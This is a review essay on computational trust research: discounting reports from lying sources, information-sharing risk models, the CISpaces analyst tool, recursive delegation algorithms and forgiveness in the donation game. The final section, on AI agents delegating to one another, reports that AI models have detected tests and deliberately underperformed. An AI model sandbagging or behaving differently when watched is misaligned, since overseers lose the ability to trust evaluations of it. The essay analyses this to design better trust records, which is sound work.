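*Reasoning with Uncertain Information and Trust*, a companion paper by Sensoy, de Mel and colleagues, including Oren, has a more lopsided case. An informant with ten good reports and twelve bad ones says that vehicles are moving along a road, while acoustic sensors with a thousand good outcomes and no failures indicate that they are not. The trust formula gives the sensors a factor of 1.01, which would strengthen their report, so the formula needs a cap at 1. (The paper prints 0.386 for the informant and 0.842 for the sensors, but these values do not follow from its formula.) Discounting by evidence leaves the sensors' report unchanged and cuts the informant's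 by about half.

### Liars who change their names

Şensoy and colleagues tested the four methods in a simulation with 100 categories and relations linked by random rules. Each of ten sources was the expert on ten of these categories and relations. In each of ten rounds, a truster collected opinions about a new individual, resolved any conflicts and drew its conclusions. It then learned the truth and updated its trust in the sources. They measured error by adding the difference in belief to the difference in disbelief between the truster's conclusion and the truth.

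Half the sources were liars, who usually swapped belief and disbelief in their reports. Honest sources gave the truth with a little noise 90 percent of the time and a false report the other 10 percent. Simple liars lied every time, while strategic liars behaved honestly until the truster relied on them, then lied and returned under a new identity so that the lie never entered their record.

Deleting both reports did worst against simple liars, and deleting only the less trusted one did much better. The two discounting methods did better still, with discounting by trust slightly ahead. Against strategic liars, discounting by evidence was clearly better after the first few rounds, and it held up better than the other methods when the experimenters varied the share of liars. When honest sources never erred and liars always lied, all four methods performed alike, because the truster soon discounted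 the liars so heavily that no conflicts arose.

The advantage against strategic liars comes from their short records. A liar with three good outcomes under a new name has a trust of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.82 of an honest source with eight good outcomes and one bad. But with $\kappa=1$, the liar's $v$ is 25 and the honest source's is 60.5, so the liar's report is discounted more. This works only on liars who lie early. One that waits for nine good outcomes has a $v$ of 121, and most of the discount then falls on the honest source's report. A patient liar would build a clean record, which is an argument for a lower $\kappa$ where such liars are likely.

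Both papers assume one source per statement. If several sources report on the same thing, the truster keeps one, for instance the most trusted, and loses whatever it could have learned from their agreement. *TRIBE* (2013), by Şensoy, de Mel and colleagues without Oren, uses conflicts between the opinions of several sources to revise trust in each source before fusing the opinions. It reports significantly better results than existing methods when some sources are malicious. *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) also revises trust before fusion, lowering it according to the degree of conflict. It points out that the field has no benchmark for comparing models of trust discounting, so it is hard to say which revision method is best outside each author's own simulation.

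### Deciding what to reveal

An agent also relies on others when it shares information, because the recipient may misuse it or pass it on. For example, someone who wears a motion sensor may want a doctor to know how many calories they burn, but not want anyone to work out when they are asleep. Bisdikian, Tang, Cerutti and Oren published a model of this problem in 2013 and extended it in *Reasoning about the Impacts of Information Sharing* (Tang, Cerutti and colleagues, 2015).

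The 2013 model has three quantities. The sender discloses a share $x$ of what it knows, from 0 to 1. The recipient infers an amount $y$, which may be more than it was told because it has knowledge of its own. What it infers then has an impact $z$ on the sender. If the impact depends only on what the recipient infers, its probability density is

$$f(z\mid x)=\int_0^1 f(z\mid y)\,f(y\mid x)\,dy$$

The sender has one $f(z\mid y)$ curve for benefits, which reflects its trust that the recipient will use the information as intended, and another for harms, which reflects its distrust.

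The 2015 paper replaces the curves with tables of probabilities and adds a network. Each link has a table giving the chance that an agent who receives one message passes on another. Multiplying the tables along a path gives the chance of each message arriving at the far end, and where several paths lead to the same recipient, the model averages them. If $x$ now stands for the resulting list of chances, the expected net benefit from one recipient is

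$$E=\left(b^{\top}Z_B-r^{\top}Z_R\right)I\,x$$

where $I$ holds the chances of each inference from each message, $Z_B$ and $Z_R$ the chances of each benefit and harm given an inference, and $b$ and $r$ their sizes. The sender adds this up over all recipients and picks the messages with the highest total.

In the paper's example, British intelligence knows that Germany will invade France, and it wants two spies in France, James and Alec, to use the news to recruit agents. If it gets out that Britain knows the invader is Germany, the agency will lose a valuable source there. It can tell the spies that Germany will invade, or only that "a European country" will. James, who is loyal but not clever, has a 0.2 probability of working out from the vaguer message that the invader is Germany. The probability is 0.6 for Alec, who is clever but may not be loyal.

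Recruitment brings in 10,000 or 120,000, and the harm is either a captured spy, at 20,000, or a lost source, at 100,000. Combining these with the paper's probabilities gives the following expected benefit minus expected harm, in thousands:

| What the spy concludes | James | Alec |
|---|---|---|
| A European country | 54 − 28 = 26 | 65 − 28 = 37 |
| Germany | 65 − 36 = 29 | 98 − 92 = 6 |

The agency wants James to know and Alec not to, but it can reach them only through two handlers. Bob passes everything to James unchanged and gives Alec the precise message only 20 percent of the time. Alice deals only with Alec and gives him the precise message 90 percent of the time.

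| Message to Bob | Message to Alice | Chance Alec concludes "Germany" | Total net benefit (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Precise | 0.82 | 40.58 |
| Precise | Vague | 0.64 | 46.16 |
| Vague | Precise | 0.78 | 39.42 |
| Vague | Vague | 0.60 | 45.00 |

The best plan is to tell Bob the truth and give Alice the vague version, because Bob usually makes the message vaguer before it reaches Alec.

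That answer depends on averaging the two paths, which seems wrong here. Alec hears from both handlers, so he knows the invader is Germany if either gives him the precise message. Under the best plan, the probability of this is 0.2, but averaging gives 0.1. Correcting for this lowers the plan's total to 44.92, just below the 45.00 for sending both handlers the vague message. Tang and colleagues do say that averaging assumes the two paths have equal influence and that other rules may suit other networks.

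Maximising an expected total also hides the size of the risk. Under the recommended plan, there is a 61 percent chance that the agency loses its source in Germany because of Alec. Tang and colleagues mention that a sender could rule out any plan in which some agent brings a net loss, but this would not exclude Alec, whose expected benefit is still positive. The total also counts the loss of the source twice if both spies leak, although the agency can lose it only once.

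In practice the hardest part would be filling in the tables, because the sender must already know how each intermediary alters messages, what each recipient can infer and what each would do with that information. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the number of contacts, although the authors suggest shortcuts. They planned a test on a real coalition task but were having trouble getting enough data.

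### Use by people

Analysts and commanders have to make these judgements quickly and with incomplete records. In *Supporting Trust Assessment and Decision Making in Coalitions* (2014), Burnett, Norman and colleagues, including Oren, discuss how a decision maker who must get information from coalition partners can assess trust, and how to act when controls can supplement it. Burnett, Norman and Sycara had already modelled incentives, monitoring and reputation as controls in *Trust decision-making in multi-agent systems* (2011). With these controls, a truster with a doubtful source can pay for monitoring instead of having to accept or reject what the source reports.

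Experts have evaluated such methods in CISpaces, a tool for intelligence analysis that Oren helped develop. Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2022) describe the tool's design and the evaluation in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*. The analyst enters claims and links them as supporting or contradicting each other, and the program works out which sets of claims are consistent. CISpaces keeps each consistent set as a separate hypothesis for the analyst to judge, whereas trust revision turns a conflict into one adjusted set of beliefs. CISpaces also suggests questions that could defeat an argument, collects answers from groups of contributors, and records where each piece of information came from.

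The demonstration case concerns an illness and an explosion at a water pumping station in a fictional city. One hypothesis is that people fell ill because emergency crews were using contaminated local water. Tracing the claim about the crews shows that it came from a year-old report, so the hypothesis is rejected. A trust score for the source would not have caught the problem, because a reliable source could have supplied the outdated report.

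In a three-hour discussion with five experienced analysts before the evaluation, saving time emerged as by far the most important requirement for a new tool. Six other analysts, from the UK and US, then watched a ten-minute video of CISpaces and answered 35 multiple-choice questions and 17 open ones. Most median answers were favourable. The analysts considered the tool relevant to their work and likely to improve the quality of analysis, and all of them valued the record of where information came from. One explained that one item reported in several ways can look like several items.

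Their main complaint was the time it takes to build the diagrams. One analyst expected the work to take ten times as long and said that "time is the one thing that analysts don't have". Ease of use also scored less well, and the analysts worried about compatibility with existing systems and about security restrictions on sharing. Several thought the tool better suited to training or longer-term analysis than to urgent work. *CISpaces.org* (Cerutti, 2018) presents a successor, intended to complement human expertise, that extracts claims from social media and drafts reports automatically, which could spare analysts some of the labour.

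The six analysts had watched the tool but not worked with it, so their favourable answers are first impressions. Toniolo and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of what would make analysts adopt CISpaces. It implied that better output made the tool seem less useful, and they attribute such results to the small sample. The study measured opinions of the tool and did not test whether analysts who use it reach more accurate conclusions.

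## Choosing whom to delegate to and whom to help

A truster often uses its opinions of other agents to decide which one to give a task. It can form those opinions by counting each agent's successes and failures if the agent that receives a task also does it. In *Sub-delegation and trust* (2012), Chris Burnett and Oren studied the case where the agent passes the task on, so the outcome is mostly evidence about somebody else. Outsourcing often works this way. In *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation* (2023), Oren describes a company that wants to search for oil. It hires a firm to find a ship, and that firm hires another to choose the crew. If something goes wrong, the oil company has to decide whom to blame.

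Oren shows the problem with six agents. Agent a can delegate to b or c. Agent b can pass the task to d or e, c can pass it only to f, and d, e and f do the work. Oren specifies only that e is more reliable than f, and f more reliable than d, so suppose e succeeds 90 percent of the time, f 60 percent and d 30 percent. Agent a's first task goes through b to d, which fails. Its next task goes through c to f, which succeeds. The evidence formula now gives a an expected value of 1/3 for b and 2/3 for c, so a favours c and gives up its only route to e, the most reliable worker, because b happened to pick d.

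Burnett and Oren studied how to share credit and blame, in the form of higher or lower trust, according to each agent's position in the chain. Suppose the agent doing the work gets the full amount and the agent one step back gets half. After the same two tasks, a's expected value is 0.4 for b and 0.6 for c. The gap is smaller, but a still prefers c. Changing the shares won't fix this, because a keeps only a single number for b, which doesn't record that b has another supplier it has never tried.

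### Bandits in a chain

Agent a must also decide when to stick with the best agent it knows and when to try one that might be better. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The usual measure of a strategy is its regret, the success it loses by not always making the best choice.

Afanador, Baptista and Oren (2018), in *An Adversarial Algorithm for Delegation*, adapted four standard bandit rules. Each agent in the chain uses the rule to choose between the neighbours it can delegate to and a dummy neighbour that stands for doing the task itself. Every agent in the chain then learns whether the task succeeded.

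- ε-greedy picks the neighbour with the best success rate, except for a small share ε of the time, when it picks at random.
- UCB1 adds a bonus for lack of evidence to each success rate and picks the highest total. The bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln n/n_j}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks so far and $n_j$ the number given to neighbour $j$.
- Thompson sampling draws a random success rate from each neighbour's Beta curve and picks the highest draw.
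- The Gittins index scores each neighbour by the best average reward it offers over time, with later rewards counting for less. It is expensive to compute, so Afanador and colleagues used an approximation.

These rules work well when each option has a stable success rate. In a chain, the rates change because b is learning at the same time as a. At first, b might divide its tasks evenly between d and e and succeed 60 percent of the time. Once it has learned to use e, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. If a's record covers 20 tasks from each period, b's average success rate in that record is 75 percent, which is lower than its current rate.

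### The quitting game

Afanador and colleagues therefore tried game theory. In a quitting game, players repeatedly choose whether to continue or quit, and the game ends as soon as anyone quits. In their version, continuing means delegating and quitting means doing the task. Their algorithm, DIG, first has agent $i$ calculate a probability of delegating to each neighbour $j$:

$$x_{ij}=\frac{r_{i,1}-r_{i,0}}{r_{i,j}-r_j}$$

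Here $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,0}$ are $i$'s rewards for doing the task when the neighbour is or is not willing to delegate further, $r_{i,j}$ is $i$'s reward from delegating to $j$, and $r_j$ is $j$'s reward. The agent selects the neighbour with the highest expected reward and delegates if the probability passes a random threshold, but otherwise does the task itself. A neighbour that receives the task compares its own rewards and either does the task or repeats the procedure with its neighbours.

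Afanador, Baptista and Oren (2019), in *Algorithms for Recursive Delegation*, tested DIG on five network layouts. Each had 156 agents, and each run lasted 1,000 trials, with 100 sets of starting values. The probabilities of success were:

| Network | DIG | Gittins index | UCB1 | Thompson | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.975 | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.947 | 0.927 |
| Random | 0.985 | 0.974 | 0.858 | 0.906 | 0.931 |
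| Lattice | 0.969 | 0.927 | 0.933 | 0.886 | 0.866 |
| Lattice with joined edges | 0.959 | 0.937 | 0.943 | 0.811 | 0.863 |
| Scale-free (a few agents have most links) | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.966 | 0.831 | 0.818 |

DIG did best on four of the five network types. On scale-free networks, UCB1 had a higher success rate and lower regret, so the abstract's claim that DIG is consistently superior is overstated.

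The comparison may also make DIG look better than it is. DIG starts from rewards sampled from each agent's capabilities, while the bandit rules learn only from successes and failures. Afanador and colleagues also took their Thompson sampling from a Bayesian algorithm "with no exploration", although Thompson sampling explores through random draws. On random networks in the 2018 test, DIG settled on chains of only two agents, so some of its success there probably came from avoiding long chains.

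The theory behind DIG is weaker than its test results. Quitting games with two or three players always have a near-equilibrium in which the players' strategies stay fixed, but delegation usually involves more players, and the 2018 paper acknowledges that it has no such guarantee for larger games. In some equilibria, the task might never get done. The 2019 paper bounds the number of samples DIG needs, which grows with the number of agents $n$ as $n\log(n/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of error. For 156 agents, an error of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, the proof requires about 1,750 samples, more than the 1,000 trials in a run.

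### Crediting the whole chain

DIG has no budget for delegation and no explicit rule for dividing the proceeds. *A Coalitional Algorithm for Recursive Delegation* adds both and treats each delegation chain as a coalition. The algorithm chooses delegates by their Shapley value, an agent's average contribution over every order in which the members could join.

Suppose a and c can produce 20 together, and a, c and f can produce 60. Every other group produces nothing, because tasks start with a and reach f only through c. Averaging what each agent adds over the six orders in which they could join gives a and c 23.3 each and f 13.3. Agent c gets more than f even when f does the work, because f is useless to a without c. Agent b deserved the same kind of credit for its link to e. The Myerson value is calculated the same way, except that a disconnected group is worth only the sum of its connected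 parts.

The paper divides the actual proceeds by a separate rule. In its example, agent f completes a task worth 66.63 at the end of the delegation chain a, c, f. The three agents share this in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3, so a gets 36.34, c gets 18.17 and f gets 12.11. The rule is meant to discourage long chains, but it gives the least to the agent that does the work. The example is also inconsistent about whether a should delegate. Its diagram caps a's reward for working alone at 6.67, but its calculation uses a sampled outcome of 57.89, which is more than a earns by delegating.

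An exact Shapley value requires checking every possible group, and the number of groups doubles with each added agent. The algorithm avoids this by looking at chains of at most three. In tests with 156 agents and a limited budget, the results were:

| Method | Success, trees | Reward, trees | Success, random networks | Reward, random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIG | 0.920 | 435 | 0.966 | 387 |
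| Shapley | 0.889 | 355 | 0.890 | 330 |
| Myerson | 0.858 | 358 | 0.889 | 329 |
| Gittins index | 0.827 | 377 | 0.794 | 219 |

DIG did best on both measures. The paper recommends the coalition methods as a second-best option that uses less of the budget, but it also reports that on trees they ran out of budget at roughly the same point as DIG. It argues that their rewards are about equal to DIG's because the difference is not statistically credible. However, one of its intervals for that difference runs from about −1,424 to 1,541, which is compatible with a large advantage in either direction.

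### The return to bandits

In 2023 Oren returned to bandits with a simpler change: agent a scores the agents that would do the work and passes those scores back up the chain. Under UCB1 and Thompson sampling, b's score is the highest score among the agents it could use. Under ε-greedy, b's score also accounts for b sometimes picking at random. With ε at 0.1 and the success rates assumed earlier, b scores $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.6=0.87$ and c scores 0.6.

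This repairs much of the original mistake. After d's failure and f's success, ordinary Thompson sampling gives a one chance in six of going back to b. If a instead draws a success rate for each of d, e and f, the chance rises to two in five, because e is untried and its draw may be high. (Both figures use the Beta curves from the evidence formula.)

Oren compared each rule with its ordinary version on 100 random networks of 20 agents, with a 0.3 probability of a link between any two. The new versions had lower regret for Thompson sampling, Beta-UCB (which replaces UCB1's bonus with the spread of the Beta curve) and, by a small margin, ε-greedy. The new version of UCB1 had higher regret. Oren attributes this to excessive exploration, and the size of the bonus supports that explanation. With the bonus multiplied by 3, as in the main test, an agent that has done 100 of the first 1,000 tasks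 still gets a bonus of 1.1, which is more than the difference between always failing and always succeeding.

Thompson sampling kept its advantage with 10 and 50 agents and with denser links. With 50 agents, the new Beta-UCB was still behind the ordinary version after 20,000 rounds, though it was catching up. On scale-free networks, the old and new versions performed almost identically because agents had few choices. Oren did not test DIG, so the results don't show whether the improved Thompson sampling would beat it.

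The new versions also need far more information, because the model assumes that every agent can see the whole network. A subcontractor may prefer to hide its suppliers. Oren notes that an agent might claim credit for a success without revealing who did the work, then name the supplier when something fails. The computation could also become impractical. If ten agents can all delegate to one another, 986,410 chains start from each of them, and a program that followed every chain would soon have too many to process. Oren reduced the work for Thompson sampling by drawing one sample for each worker and reusing it.

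### Whom to help

Agents also use reputation to decide whether to help another agent that may never be able to help them in return. In the donation game, a standard model of this choice, a randomly chosen donor can give up 0.1 units so that a randomly chosen recipient gains 1. The donor can gain only a better reputation, which may lead others to help it later.

*Generosity and the Emergence of Forgiveness in the Donation Game* (Griffiths and Oren, 2023) starts from Nowak and Sigmund's version of the game. Each agent keeps an image score from −5 to +5 for every other agent, adding a point when it sees that agent donate and subtracting one when it sees that agent refuse. An agent donates if the recipient's score is at least the donor's threshold. A generation of 100 agents has 300 encounters, and agents that earn more leave more offspring, which usually inherit their parents' thresholds.

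Griffiths and Oren added two kinds of error. Donations sometimes fail, and observers sometimes mistake a donation for a refusal or the reverse. An error can spread from one agent to another. For example, an agent whose donation fails may see its score drop from 0 to −1. A donor with a threshold of 0 then refuses to help that agent and loses a point for refusing, even though it followed its own rule. In the simulations, average earnings fell as errors became more common, and mistaken observations did more damage than failed donations.

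Generosity can limit this damage. Schmid and colleagues had found that when reputations were only good or bad, excusing bad behaviour when judging others reduced cooperation, while a little undeserved help could increase it. With eleven possible scores, Griffiths and Oren found that both kinds of generosity raised earnings, undeserved help more so. Varying the probability of being generous between 1 and 5 percent made little difference.

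These probabilities were the same for every agent. Griffiths and Oren also tested forgiveness, which depends on the other agent's score $s$ and on an inherited tendency $f$:

$$p=e^{(s-5)/f}$$

At the highest tendency they allowed, 1.67, the chance of forgiveness is 55 percent for a score of 4, 5 percent for a score of 0 and 0.25 percent for −5. (The paper gives about 0.5 for a score of 0, which appears to be a misplaced decimal point.)

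Forgiving donors, who sometimes help recipients below their threshold, raised average earnings moderately. Forgiving observers, who sometimes overlook a refusal, made almost no difference when observers saw 80 percent of encounters, and helped somewhat when they saw more. Griffiths and Oren suggest that overlooking refusals makes scores less accurate. The formula also sets the chance of forgiveness at 1 for a score of +5, so an agent that reaches this top score can exploit it by refusing everybody without losing a point.

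Neither kind of forgiveness did as well as generosity, which surprised Griffiths and Oren because they thought agents could evolve towards the same behaviour. But no value of $f$ gives an equal chance at every score. Undeserved help also leaves the donor worse off and mainly benefits others, so evolution may favour agents that leave it to others. Generous populations cooperated more with a little noise than with none, which Griffiths and Oren could not fully explain. Their mathematical analysis covered only a few agents and at most eight scores. Oren's publication list at the University of Aberdeen includes a later journal article on the subject, *Generosity and Forgiveness: The Importance of Nuanced Reputation*.

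### AI agents that delegate to one another

Recursive delegation now matters in practice because AI agents can divide up a job and pass parts of it to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, sets out five requirements for doing this safely. Its review of earlier work cites the 2004 survey by Ramchurn and colleagues but none of the Aberdeen papers on recursive delegation. Those papers cover only part of what the proposal requires.

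| Requirement | What the proposal asks for | What the Aberdeen algorithms offer |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic assessment | Current workload, resources and subcontractors | Estimates from past outcomes or sampled rewards |
| Adaptive execution | Changing delegates during a task | A new choice for the next task |
| Structural transparency | Records that help distinguish incompetence from malice | Success or failure, reported along the chain |
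| Scalable market coordination | Markets that work across the web | Tests with 10 to 156 agents |
| Systemic resilience | Limited permissions and protection against linked failures | No equivalent |

The proposal does address the hidden supplier. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report on it, so A needs to judge only how well B checks. The signature proves that B wrote the report, but not that the report is true, so A still has to weigh the report by how much it trusts B. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party certify B's checking.

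They also hold B liable to A for C's failures. That is a sensible rule for compensation, because A has no contract with C. But if A used the same rule to update its trust, A would repeat a's mistake with b, so A needs to keep who pays separate from its estimate of who will succeed next time.

All these methods assume that past behaviour predicts future behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models detected that they were being tested or deliberately underperformed. They conclude that good test performance may not carry over to real use.

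The effect of this on a trust score is inferred here from the evidence formula and is not Oren's view. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 100 tests. Its expected value is 101/102, or 0.99, with an uncertainty of 0.02. If it suspected it was being tested in 96 of them, only the other four show how it behaves without that suspicion. Those four alone give an expected value of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.33. The 96 are still evidence of how the model will behave in real use if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, or if it is just as suspicious in real use, but the test record cannot show whether either is true. A cautious truster would keep separate records for tests and real work, and give the test record less weight until it had seen enough real work to compare them.
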